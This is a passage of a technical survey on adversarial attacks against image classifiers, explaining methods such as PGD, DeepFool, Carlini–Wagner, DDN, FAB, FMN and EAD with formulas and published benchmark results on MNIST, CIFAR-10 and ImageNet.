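The network trained on FGSM examples looks almost perfectly robust under FGSM but has no robustness under PGD. It classified the FGSM images more accurately than the unaltered ones, so the perturbations must have helped it find the right class. Mądry and colleagues explain that a one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to others. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, and FGSM training then works reasonably well.

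Training for robustness on CIFAR-10 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Robustness required larger networks, too. A very small MNIST network learned to classify digits well from ordinary images, but when Mądry and colleagues trained it on PGD examples, it gave the same answer for every image. A boundary that keeps a whole cube around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

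In 2017, these were the highest reported levels of robustness against such a broad set of attacks. The paper called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and it is now well below the top model's 73.71% on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Mądry and colleagues also invited other researchers to attack their networks, which tested the conjecture about first-order attacks. On the leaderboard of the *MNIST challenge* (2017), one run of 100-step PGD left the network with 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. Over the next four years, other people's attacks lowered it to 88.00%, which means the network misclassified about 160 more of the 10,000 test images. Square Attack, one of these, lowered accuracy to 88.25% without using gradients. On the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD left 47.04% accuracy, ten restarts left 45.21%, and the best entry by August 2018 left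 44.71%.

For these two networks and this norm, PGD with many restarts came within two percentage points of the best attack on each leaderboard. A single run on MNIST fell four and a half points short, so the conjecture is much better supported for PGD with restarts than for PGD as people often run it.

### What the MNIST network had learned

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single nonzero weight, so each output value depended on only one pixel. The output is zero until the pixel's brightness passes a threshold, then rises with the brightness. An L-infinity attacker can change a pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, so a pixel that starts more than $\varepsilon$ below the threshold still produces zero. The network learned these filters during adversarial training.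 When the researchers built similar filters by hand into a network without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Thresholds are a sensible defence when no pixel may change by more than 0.3. They offer much less protection against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount, because a pixel that goes from black to white crosses every threshold in between. However, thresholds do make such an attack harder to find with gradients. The filter's output is constant below the threshold, so the gradient through it is zero and doesn't indicate that a larger change would get through.

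Mądry and colleagues also attacked the same network with L2 perturbations and reported fairly good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, although some of the altered digits could have confused a person. That budget is enough to turn 20 black pixels fully white. PGD may have missed such perturbations because the gradient at those pixels was zero. If so, the network was less robust under L2 than the measured accuracy suggested.

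## Attacks that search for the smallest change

A PGD run tests a model at one budget, so measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows requires repeating the attack at each new value. A minimum-norm attack covers every budget in one run. If it finds errors on three images at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the model's measured accuracy on them is two thirds at a budget of 0.3, one third at 0.5 and zero at 1.

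The first published attack on deep networks searched for the smallest change that would fool the network. This is harder than finding an adversarial example within a fixed budget, and the attacks below differ mainly in how they get around that difficulty.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The attacker wants the smallest $\delta$ that makes the model's answer wrong. Gradient descent can shrink $\delta$, but it can't directly handle the condition that the answer be wrong, because the predicted class changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary. The gradient of the predicted class is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction towards the boundary. Minimizing the norm alone only moves the image back towards the original.

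Projection, which keeps PGD within its budget, doesn't help here either. A short formula gives the nearest point in a ball, but projecting onto the set of misclassified images would require finding the nearest one, which is the problem these attacks are meant to solve.

The usual way out is to drop the constraint and add a penalty for failing to meet it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, h(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

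Here $h$ is a function that has a useful gradient and decreases as the image gets closer to causing an error. The weight $c$ sets how much extra distance the attacker will accept for a lower $h$.

A linear example shows why $c$ matters. Suppose the margin is 4 and falls by 2 for every unit of L2 distance in the best direction, so the boundary is 2 units away. Let $h$ be the margin while it is positive and zero afterwards. After moving a distance $s$, the total is $s^2 + c \max(4 - 2s, 0)$. With $c = 1$ the minimum is at $s = 1$, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. For any $c$ of 2 or more, the minimum is at the boundary.

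The smallest weight that works in this linear case is twice the margin divided by the squared length of the gradient. If two images have the same margin but one has a gradient ten times as long, that image needs only a hundredth of the weight, so no single $c$ suits all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran a penalty attack on MNIST and found that the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000.

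On a real network, a weight that is too large is also a problem, because the first steps then follow the gradient of $h$ and almost ignore the distance. The search can settle on a misclassified image much farther from the original than necessary. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem repeatedly for each image, using different weights.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this approach to find the first adversarial examples for deep networks. For a target class $t$, they minimised

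$$c \, \|\delta\| + L_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d ,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss for the target class, such as the cross-entropy. They solved it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a version that can keep every variable within fixed limits. An outer line search then changed $c$ and ran the optimiser again.

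In this formula $c$ multiplies the size of the perturbation, whereas most later papers put it on the loss term. A larger $c$ therefore gives a smaller perturbation. The smallest perturbation comes from the largest $c$ that still yields the target class, although Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum $c$. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation.

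The search used by Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. On MNIST, they measured the root-mean-square change per pixel that reduced a network's accuracy on its training images to zero. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, it was 0.058, which over 784 pixels is an L2 norm of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than 15 times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

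### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) removed the weight $c$. Its method treats the network as linear, computes the exact smallest change that would alter the linear model's label, applies that change to the input, and repeats.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ decides the class, and the boundary is the flat surface where $s(x) = 0$. To reach it, the attacker needs a perturbation with $w \cdot \delta = -s(x)$. As with the best L2 step, the shortest such perturbation lies along $w$, and its length is $|s(x)| / \|w\|_2$:

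$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2} \, w .$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $s(x) = 10$, for example, the boundary is 2 units away and the perturbation is $(-1.2, -1.6)$.

With more than two classes, the true class $y$ has a boundary with each of the others. For class $k$, let $a_k = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ be the true class's lead over it, and let $w_k = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x)$ be the gradient of the difference that the attacker wants to increase. The distance to that boundary is $a_k / \|w_k\|_2$, and the attacker moves toward the nearest one. This may not be the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit. For example, a class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 1 is 2 units away, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 3 is only 1 unit away.

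On a real network these distances are estimates, because the gradients change as the input changes. DeepFool therefore steps to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the logits and gradients there, and repeats until the predicted class changes, which usually took fewer than three steps. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply this sum by 1.02 because the procedure often ends on the boundary and not beyond it.

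The same reasoning works for other norms. Since the most an attacker can gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, the smallest budget that overcomes a lead of $a_k$ is $a_k$ divided by that dual norm. In general, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, DeepFool picks the class $k$ with the smallest $a_k / \|w_k\|_q$ and takes the step

$$\delta_i = \frac{a_k}{\|w_k\|_q^q} \, |w_{k,i}|^{q-1} \, \text{sign}(w_{k,i}) .$$

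For $p = 2$, this is the step above. Under L-infinity, $q = 1$, and every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, $a_k / \|w_k\|_1$. For the gradient $(3, -2, 1, 0)$ and a lead of 6, the distance to the boundary is 1 under L-infinity, 1.60 under L2 and 2 under L1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS attack. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image, and timed the attacks on a laptop. On the CIFAR-10 model Network in Network, the average ratio was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for L-BFGS and 0.12 for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, L-BFGS more than 50 seconds and FGSM 0.18 seconds.

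The comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage. The researchers used one $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured the perturbations under L2, although FGSM was designed for L-infinity. When they measured both methods under L-infinity, FGSM's perturbations on that network were still three times as large, at 0.024 against 0.008.

The size of the perturbations also mattered for training. Five extra passes through the training set with DeepFool examples increased the same network's average distance to an error by about 40%, as measured by DeepFool itself. Training with FGSM examples instead raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too big. When they trained on DeepFool perturbations magnified two or three times, robustness fell.

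DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because each step moves to the boundary nearest the current image and nothing keeps the search near the original image.

### The parts of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty and tested each part of it. They were investigating defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to stop almost every existing attack. Their L2 attack minimises

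$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \, h(x'), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big( \max_{j \neq t} f_j(x') - f_t(x'), \; -\kappa \Big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $t$ is the target class.

**The margin and κ.** The inner difference is how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit. It becomes negative once the network outputs the target class. The outer maximum stops it from falling below $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty stops falling at the decision boundary, so beyond it, minimizing the distance term moves the image back towards the original. With $\kappa = 5$, the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ to find the smallest perturbations and larger values to produce high-confidence errors. The untargeted version replaces the difference with the true class's margin.

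**Pixel limits.** L-BFGS could keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by itself, but most gradient optimisers cannot. An attack can clip the image after every step, as PGD does. This can disrupt an optimiser that uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, because the optimiser does not account for the clipping. An attack can also leave the variables unbounded and clip them inside the objective. A variable can then drift far beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero and the optimiser cannot bring it back.

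Carlini and Wagner used a change of variables instead:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big) .$$

The function tanh always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the pixel value stays valid whatever number the optimiser chooses for $w_i$. However, pixels near black or white respond slowly. A small change in $w_i$ changes the pixel value by $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$ times that amount, and this factor is a half for a mid-grey pixel but only about a fiftieth at a value of 0.01. The attack used Adam, an optimiser with momentum that adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

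For each image, a binary search looks for the smallest $c$ that produces the target class. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were larger. The smallest successful $c$ gave a result within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the binary search with 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations per image. Most of this computation was a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

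**Restarts.** Like PGD, the attack can start from several random points. These points lie no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. This made the perturbations 12% smaller on average.

The optimiser works with real numbers, but an 8-bit image can store only 256 levels per coordinate, so its output has to be rounded. Earlier researchers could mostly ignore this because rounding hardly affects a change of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. The perturbations here can be as small as one or two levels, so rounding can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to valid values and, if the image no longer fooled the network, changed one pixel value at a time until it did.

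### Seven objectives compared

The choice of $h$ turned out to matter more than the way of handling the image box. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) has a comparison of seven candidates on MNIST, each with all three ways of enforcing the box. With the change of variables and randomly chosen targets, the results were:

| Objective | Mean L2 of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
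| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Difference between softmax probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's probability, up to 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| A variant with the logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Difference between logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

These distances are useful for comparing the objectives with each other. The finished attack reached a smaller average on MNIST.

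Carlini and Wagner conclude that the best and worst objectives differed about threefold in quality and that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. The table supports a milder criticism of cross-entropy, which never failed and produced perturbations about 25% larger than those from the logit difference. The three objectives based directly on softmax probabilities did much worse. Two of them failed on more than half of the attacks, and their low average perturbation sizes are misleading because they include only the successful attacks, which were the easier cases. With clipping after each step instead, these two succeeded 74% of the time, but their perturbations were more than four times as large as those from the logit difference.

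Near the original image, a confident network gives the target class a probability close to zero, and small changes to the image barely affect this probability. Carlini and Wagner report a typical gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search, around a million, is far too large near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one weight can work for the whole search.

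Cross-entropy has a different weakness. It keeps falling after the image has crossed the decision boundary, so the optimiser can keep enlarging the change to make the model more confident in the wrong class. The logit difference, cut off at zero, stops falling once the image is across the boundary, which leaves only the size of the change to minimise.

### Why the L-infinity version oscillates

Replacing the L2 term with $\|\delta\|_\infty$ gives poor results. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient affects only that coordinate. Suppose two coordinates have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces only the first, while the other term in the objective can increase the second. After the next step they may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the penalty then reduces only the second. This can repeat indefinitely while the norm hardly falls.

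Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every coordinate that exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \, h(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau, \, 0) .$$

If $\tau$ is 0.45, the penalty acts on the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 together. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the optimiser finds a solution with all changes below $\tau$, the attacker multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. The search ends when the optimiser can no longer find such a solution. Getting from 1 to 0.013, the average size of the perturbations that the attack found on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. The weight $c$ starts very low and doubles after each failure.

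### What the Carlini–Wagner attacks achieved

All the attacks succeeded on every image tested. With random targets, the mean L2 norm of the change was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. With the hardest target for each image, the means were 2.60 and 0.51.

DeepFool is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their results for the easiest target. Their mean change was 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. However, their attack had to run nine times to find the easiest of nine targets. On ImageNet, the mean change was 0.32 for the untargeted version of their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

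Under L-infinity, the new attack had a small advantage over the basic iterative method. For random targets, it needed a mean change of 0.16 against 0.19 on MNIST, and 0.013 against 0.014 on CIFAR-10. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the older method needed less change, 0.0078 against 0.0092. The new attack's advantage was proportionally larger on ImageNet, where making the network output its least likely class took a mean change of 0.01, against 0.03 with the older method.

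On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner made a classifier give images a label of their choice by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. This changes a value by one step out of 255, or about 0.004, which is too small to see. It cannot work for every image and target, since the mean change for random targets was larger, at 0.006.

Under L2 and L-infinity, the attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier ones, although none took longer than a few minutes per image. This was fast enough for an attacker with one image to change, but too slow for a developer who needs new adversarial examples at every training step.

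### Separating direction from length

The slow part is the search for $c$, which exists only to balance distance against error. Rony and colleagues removed it by handling the two separately, in an attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). The gradient decides the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule decides its length:

1. Take a step of a set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and add it to the perturbation.
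2. If the image before this step already fooled the model, reduce the allowed length by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the allowed length.
4. Clip the pixel values to the image box, round them, and repeat.

Suppose the boundary is 0.5 away and the allowed length starts at 1. Fourteen reductions bring it to 0.49, the image no longer fools the model, and the length goes up again. The image then moves back and forth across the boundary while the gradient steps keep turning the perturbation towards places where the boundary is closer. One increase followed by one decrease multiplies the length by 0.9975, so it also slowly shrinks.

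The 5% reduction is based on the precision of 8-bit images. A hundred such reductions shrink a perturbation of length 1 to about 0.006, roughly the point where rounding leaves a change of one level in one coordinate. The attack can therefore reach the smallest possible perturbation within 100 steps, if that perturbation is adversarial.

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset with one graphics card. They gave the Carlini–Wagner attack nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps:

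| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 in 857 s | 0.154 in 1,793 s | 0.469 in 127,756 s |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 in 1.5 s | 0.150 in 4.7 s | 0.383 in 594 s |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 in 14.9 s | 0.148 in 47.6 s | 0.362 in 5,934 s |

The distances are mean L2 norms, and the times are for all 1,000 images. On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes and found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack did in 35 hours. With 100 steps, DDN failed on 0.4% of those images. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack still found slightly smaller perturbations, with a mean of 0.280 against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

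Rony and colleagues tested the version of DeepFool in a public software library. The changes it found on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.18, far below the 0.85 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for their own re-implementation on a network of the same design. The gap more likely comes from the code than from a difference between the networks, because the two papers' figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack were close, at 0.154 and 0.17. On ImageNet, the public version's changes averaged 0.38, less than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, but it failed on 1.5% of the images. On MNIST, it failed on almost a quarter of them.

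DDN was fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on its examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 under the strongest combination of three attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 56.1%, but they had trained it to resist L-infinity attacks.

### Following the boundary back to the original image

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, went back to DeepFool's linear approximation and corrected several of its weaknesses. Their attack, FAB, also finds the nearest estimated boundary at each step, under L1, L2 or L-infinity. It then computes two projections onto this boundary, one from the current image and one from the original image, and moves to a point between them:

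$$x^{i+1} = (1 - \alpha) \, P(x^i) + \alpha \, P(x) .$$

Here $P$ gives the nearest point on the estimated boundary. With $\alpha = 0$, this would be close to DeepFool. A positive $\alpha$ draws the search towards the part of the boundary nearest the original image. The attack sets $\alpha$ from the distances of the current and original images to the estimated boundary. It caps $\alpha$ at 0.1 on small images because the linear estimate is made at the current image and may be wrong farther away.

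FAB also accounts for the image box when it computes the projection. DeepFool ignores the box when it computes the step and clips the result afterwards, which can leave the image short of the boundary. For example, if an image has two coordinates, $(0.9, 0.2)$, and the boundary is where they add up to 1.5, the nearest point on the boundary is $(1.1, 0.4)$. Clipping turns this into $(1, 0.4)$, which adds up to only 1.4. The nearest point on the boundary and inside the box is $(1, 0.5)$. An algorithm that takes about as long as sorting the coordinates can find such points exactly.

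DeepFool stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. FAB goes slightly past the estimated boundary, and whenever the model misclassifies the result, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. It therefore keeps crossing the boundary at ever smaller distances from the original. Finally, it takes three steps along the line between its best result and the original to remove any excess change.

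The attack has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its path. It estimates the distance to a boundary as a logit difference divided by the length of its gradient, so the constant cancels out. PGD on the cross-entropy loss is sensitive to this constant, since very large logits make the gradient vanish.

Croce and Hein tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Under L2, the average accuracy left after the attack was 35.6% for FAB, 44.9% for PGD, 45.1% for Carlini–Wagner and 56.1% for DeepFool, with 100 restarts each for FAB and PGD. Under L-infinity, FAB and PGD were nearly equal, at 45.5% and 46.1%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger under both norms. Under L2, for example, accuracy was 31.8% after PGD and 33.2% after FAB.

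A minimum-norm attack saves the most time when a researcher wants to test several budgets. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover the five budgets. FAB with 10 restarts took 1,209 seconds and was almost as good. FAB needs a gradient for every class, so it requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein reduce this by considering one likely wrong class at a time.

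### A budget that adapts during the attack

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's idea to other norms. Its attack, FMN, is essentially PGD with a perturbation budget that changes after every step.

Until the attack finds its first error, it estimates the remaining distance to the boundary with DeepFool's formula, which divides the margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. It sets the budget to the current size of the perturbation plus this estimate, so the first step can be about the right length and the attacker doesn't have to guess a starting budget. After the first error, the budget shrinks by a small percentage each time the model misclassifies the image and grows by a small percentage each time it doesn't. After each misclassification, the attack also caps the budget at the size of the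 smallest successful perturbation so far. The percentage decreases over time, so the swings around the boundary get smaller.

Between these adjustments, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin, then projects the perturbation back within the budget if it is too large. DDN instead always rescales the perturbation to the full allowed length. Pintor and colleagues argue that this constant rescaling works badly under norms that favour sparse changes, because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby perturbations.

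They compared the L2 attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for L-infinity. They also included the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image of another class and follows the boundary towards the original:

| Attack | Median L2, settings tuned per image | Median L2, one setting for all | Milliseconds per query | Queries to come within 10% of the final result |
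|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 25.9 | 67 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 26.6 | 22 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 24.1 | 13 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 84.3 | 18 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 28 |

Each attack had about 1,000 queries per run, where a query is one pass of an image through the network. When the researchers tried 10 to 16 configurations or starting points on each image and kept the best result, the attacks differed by about 10%. With one setting for all images, the gap grew to 30%, and the results of DDN and FMN worsened the least. Much of the difference between these attacks therefore comes from how much tuning they need. Under L-infinity, the median perturbations after tuning were almost the same for FAB, Brendel–Bethge and FMN, at 0.032 or 0.033.

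Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries each. At an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled ResNet18 on 65.8% of the images and PGD on 61.7%. FMN did not receive this budget in advance, and the same run also gives its success rate at every other budget.

### The MNIST network under L2

The attacks disagree far more about one network. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network for L-infinity and found it fairly accurate under L2 as well, even at a budget of 4.5. Croce and Hein attacked the same network on 500 images and measured its accuracy:

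| Attack | L2 budget of 1.5 | L2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| FAB, one run | 47.0% | 15.6% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 12.2% | 0.2% |

The network had almost no robustness at an L2 distance of 2, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. Four of the five attacks missed many of the errors the fifth found.

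Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to using the gradient's direction but not its length. This can't be the full explanation, because PGD's normalised step under L2 also discards the length. Unlike PGD, which has to stay within the budget throughout, FAB can find a distant error first and work its way back, which may also help. The Carlini–Wagner attack can do this too, but it did slightly worse than PGD at 1.5 and clearly worse at 2.

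Results from FMN support the lower figures. With settings tuned for each image, the median perturbation on this network had an L2 norm of 1.23 for FMN, 1.36 for FAB and 4.22 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

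## Attacks under the L1 norm

An L1 bound limits the total change to an image but not how the attacker spreads it. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the usual budget of 12 could change all 3,072 coordinates by about one step out of 255 each, but researchers generally expect L1 attacks to make a few large changes.

Good L1 attacks took longer to develop than L2 and L-infinity attacks. Ordinary gradient steps work poorly under the L1 norm, and early attacks did not fully account for the limited range of valid pixel values.

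### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

Suppose each unit of change to a single coordinate lowers the attacker's objective by $g$, and the attacker adds the square of the change as a penalty. The total is $-g\delta + \delta^2$, which is smallest at $\delta = g/2$. This is zero only if $g$ is zero, because the slope of $\delta^2$ approaches zero as $\delta$ does, so a very small change adds almost no penalty.

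The penalty $\beta|\delta|$ has the same slope, $\beta$, all the way down to zero. If a coordinate gains less than $\beta$ per unit of change, the attacker does best to leave it alone. With both penalties, the best change is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sign}(g)\,\max(|g| - \beta, \, 0) .$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, coordinates with gains of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 change by 0.4, 0.05 and 0. Under the squared penalty alone, they would change by 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05.

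### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. Their elastic-net attack minimises

$$c \, h(x') + \beta \, \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in [0,1]^d ,$$

where $h$ is the same function of the logits that Carlini and Wagner used. With $\beta = 0$, this is the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. The name comes from statistics, where an elastic net is a mix of L1 and squared L2 penalties that helps researchers choose which variables to keep in a model.

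The L1 term has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. An ordinary gradient optimiser tends to step back and forth over the kink without landing on it, so few coordinates return exactly to their original values. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms only, which leads to a point $z$, and then handles the L1 term separately with a shrink-and-threshold step:

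$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta, \, 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta, \, 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta . \end{cases}$$

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.01. If the gradient step takes it to 0.53, the shrink step moves it back to 0.52. If the gradient step takes it only to 0.505, the shrink step returns it to exactly 0.5. The minimum and maximum keep the value inside the image box, so the attack needs no change of variables. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off, within the box, between staying close to $z$ and keeping the L1 norm small.

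The full attack adds momentum and runs a binary search for $c$, with nine rounds of 1,000 steps each. It then returns one of the successful images it found, either the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty or the one whose change from the original has the smallest L1 norm.

Raising $\beta$ lowers the L1 norm of the adversarial change but increases its L2 and L-infinity norms. On MNIST, with random targets and the elastic-net rule, the mean L1 norm fell from 22.6 at $\beta = 0$ to 17.4 at 0.001 and 13.6 at 0.01. Over the same range, the mean L2 norm rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and the mean L-infinity norm from 0.51 to 0.85. A very large $\beta$ can increase the L1 norm too, because it removes changes necessary for the attack. With the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, the mean L1 norm was 5.2 at $\beta = 0.005$ but 6.6 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their main experiments.

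The EAD paper also tries to solve the same problem with Carlini and Wagner's change of variables and the Adam optimiser. On MNIST, the mean L1 norm then stayed between 22 and 23 whatever the value of $\beta$. The paper attributes this to the optimiser's difficulty with the kink in the L1 norm at zero, but the two methods also weight the L1 penalty differently. The textbook version of the shrink step uses a threshold of $\beta$ times the step size, while EAD uses $\beta$ itself. Since the step size starts at 0.01 and then decreases, EAD behaves as if the L1 penalty were at least a hundred times heavier than in the formula. At $\beta = 0.01$, the L1 term in the formula adds only about 0.2 to a squared L2 distance of about 4, so it would have had little effect even with a perfect optimiser.

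### What EAD achieved

The main comparison used random targets, with 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The figures are means over successful attacks:

| Attack | MNIST, L1 | CIFAR-10, L1 | ImageNet, L1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 version | 32.9 | 17.5 | 526 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
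| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 | 8.2 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.1 | 6.1 | 41 | 0.61 | 0.170 |

All the attacks succeeded every time, except for the iterative gradient attack on ImageNet, which succeeded 77% of the time. That attack is a weak L1 baseline because it rescales the whole gradient to the chosen L1 length, so it moves in the same dense direction as its L2 version. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a better baseline. Compared with it, EAD cut the L1 norm by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by 82% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet its largest change to any coordinate was about ten times as large (0.29 versus 0.03).

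EAD's images also transferred better between networks. Chen and colleagues made adversarial digits for an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a network protected by defensive distillation. They tried a range of values for $\kappa$, which sets how confident the first network must be in its error. At the best value for each attack, EAD's digits fooled the second network 98.6% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner digits 87.4%. For the hardest target class, the rates were 87% for EAD and 30.5% for Carlini–Wagner. Chen and colleagues argue that the shrink step makes the perturbation more robust by keeping only the larger changes.

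### Spreading the gradient step

EAD computes up to 9,000 gradients per image, which is far too many for adversarial training. PGD is the natural alternative, but its standard form works poorly under L1. The best L1 step for a linear score changes only one coordinate, so ten steps change at most ten coordinates, too few to use up a budget of 12. Some steps may have no effect, because the coordinate with the largest gradient may already be at the limit of its allowed range.

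Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, needed a fast L1 attack because they wanted to train models against several norms at once. Their Sparse L1 Descent attack (SLIDE) spreads each step over the coordinates with the largest gradients:

1. Compute the gradient and keep only the entries whose absolute value is at or above a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, this leaves 31 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.
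2. Replace each remaining entry with its sign, and divide by the number of entries kept.
3. Multiply by the step size, add the result to the perturbation, and project the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

When Croce and Hein later ran SLIDE with a budget of 12, they used a step size of 3.06, which moves each of the 31 coordinates by about 0.1. If the loss is linear, this step increases it less than the ideal step would, but a few dozen steps can change hundreds of coordinates.

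Projecting onto the L1 ball uses the same kind of shrinking as EAD. The attacker subtracts the same amount, $\lambda$, from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, choosing $\lambda$ so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to the budget. For instance, with a budget of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the changes $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ become $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$.

### Why clipping after projection wastes budget

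Projecting onto the L1 ball does not keep pixel values within their valid range, so SLIDE and a similar attack from 2020 clipped the values after projecting. The result always satisfies both constraints, but clipping removes part of the change, and the attacks do not use the freed L1 budget on other coordinates.

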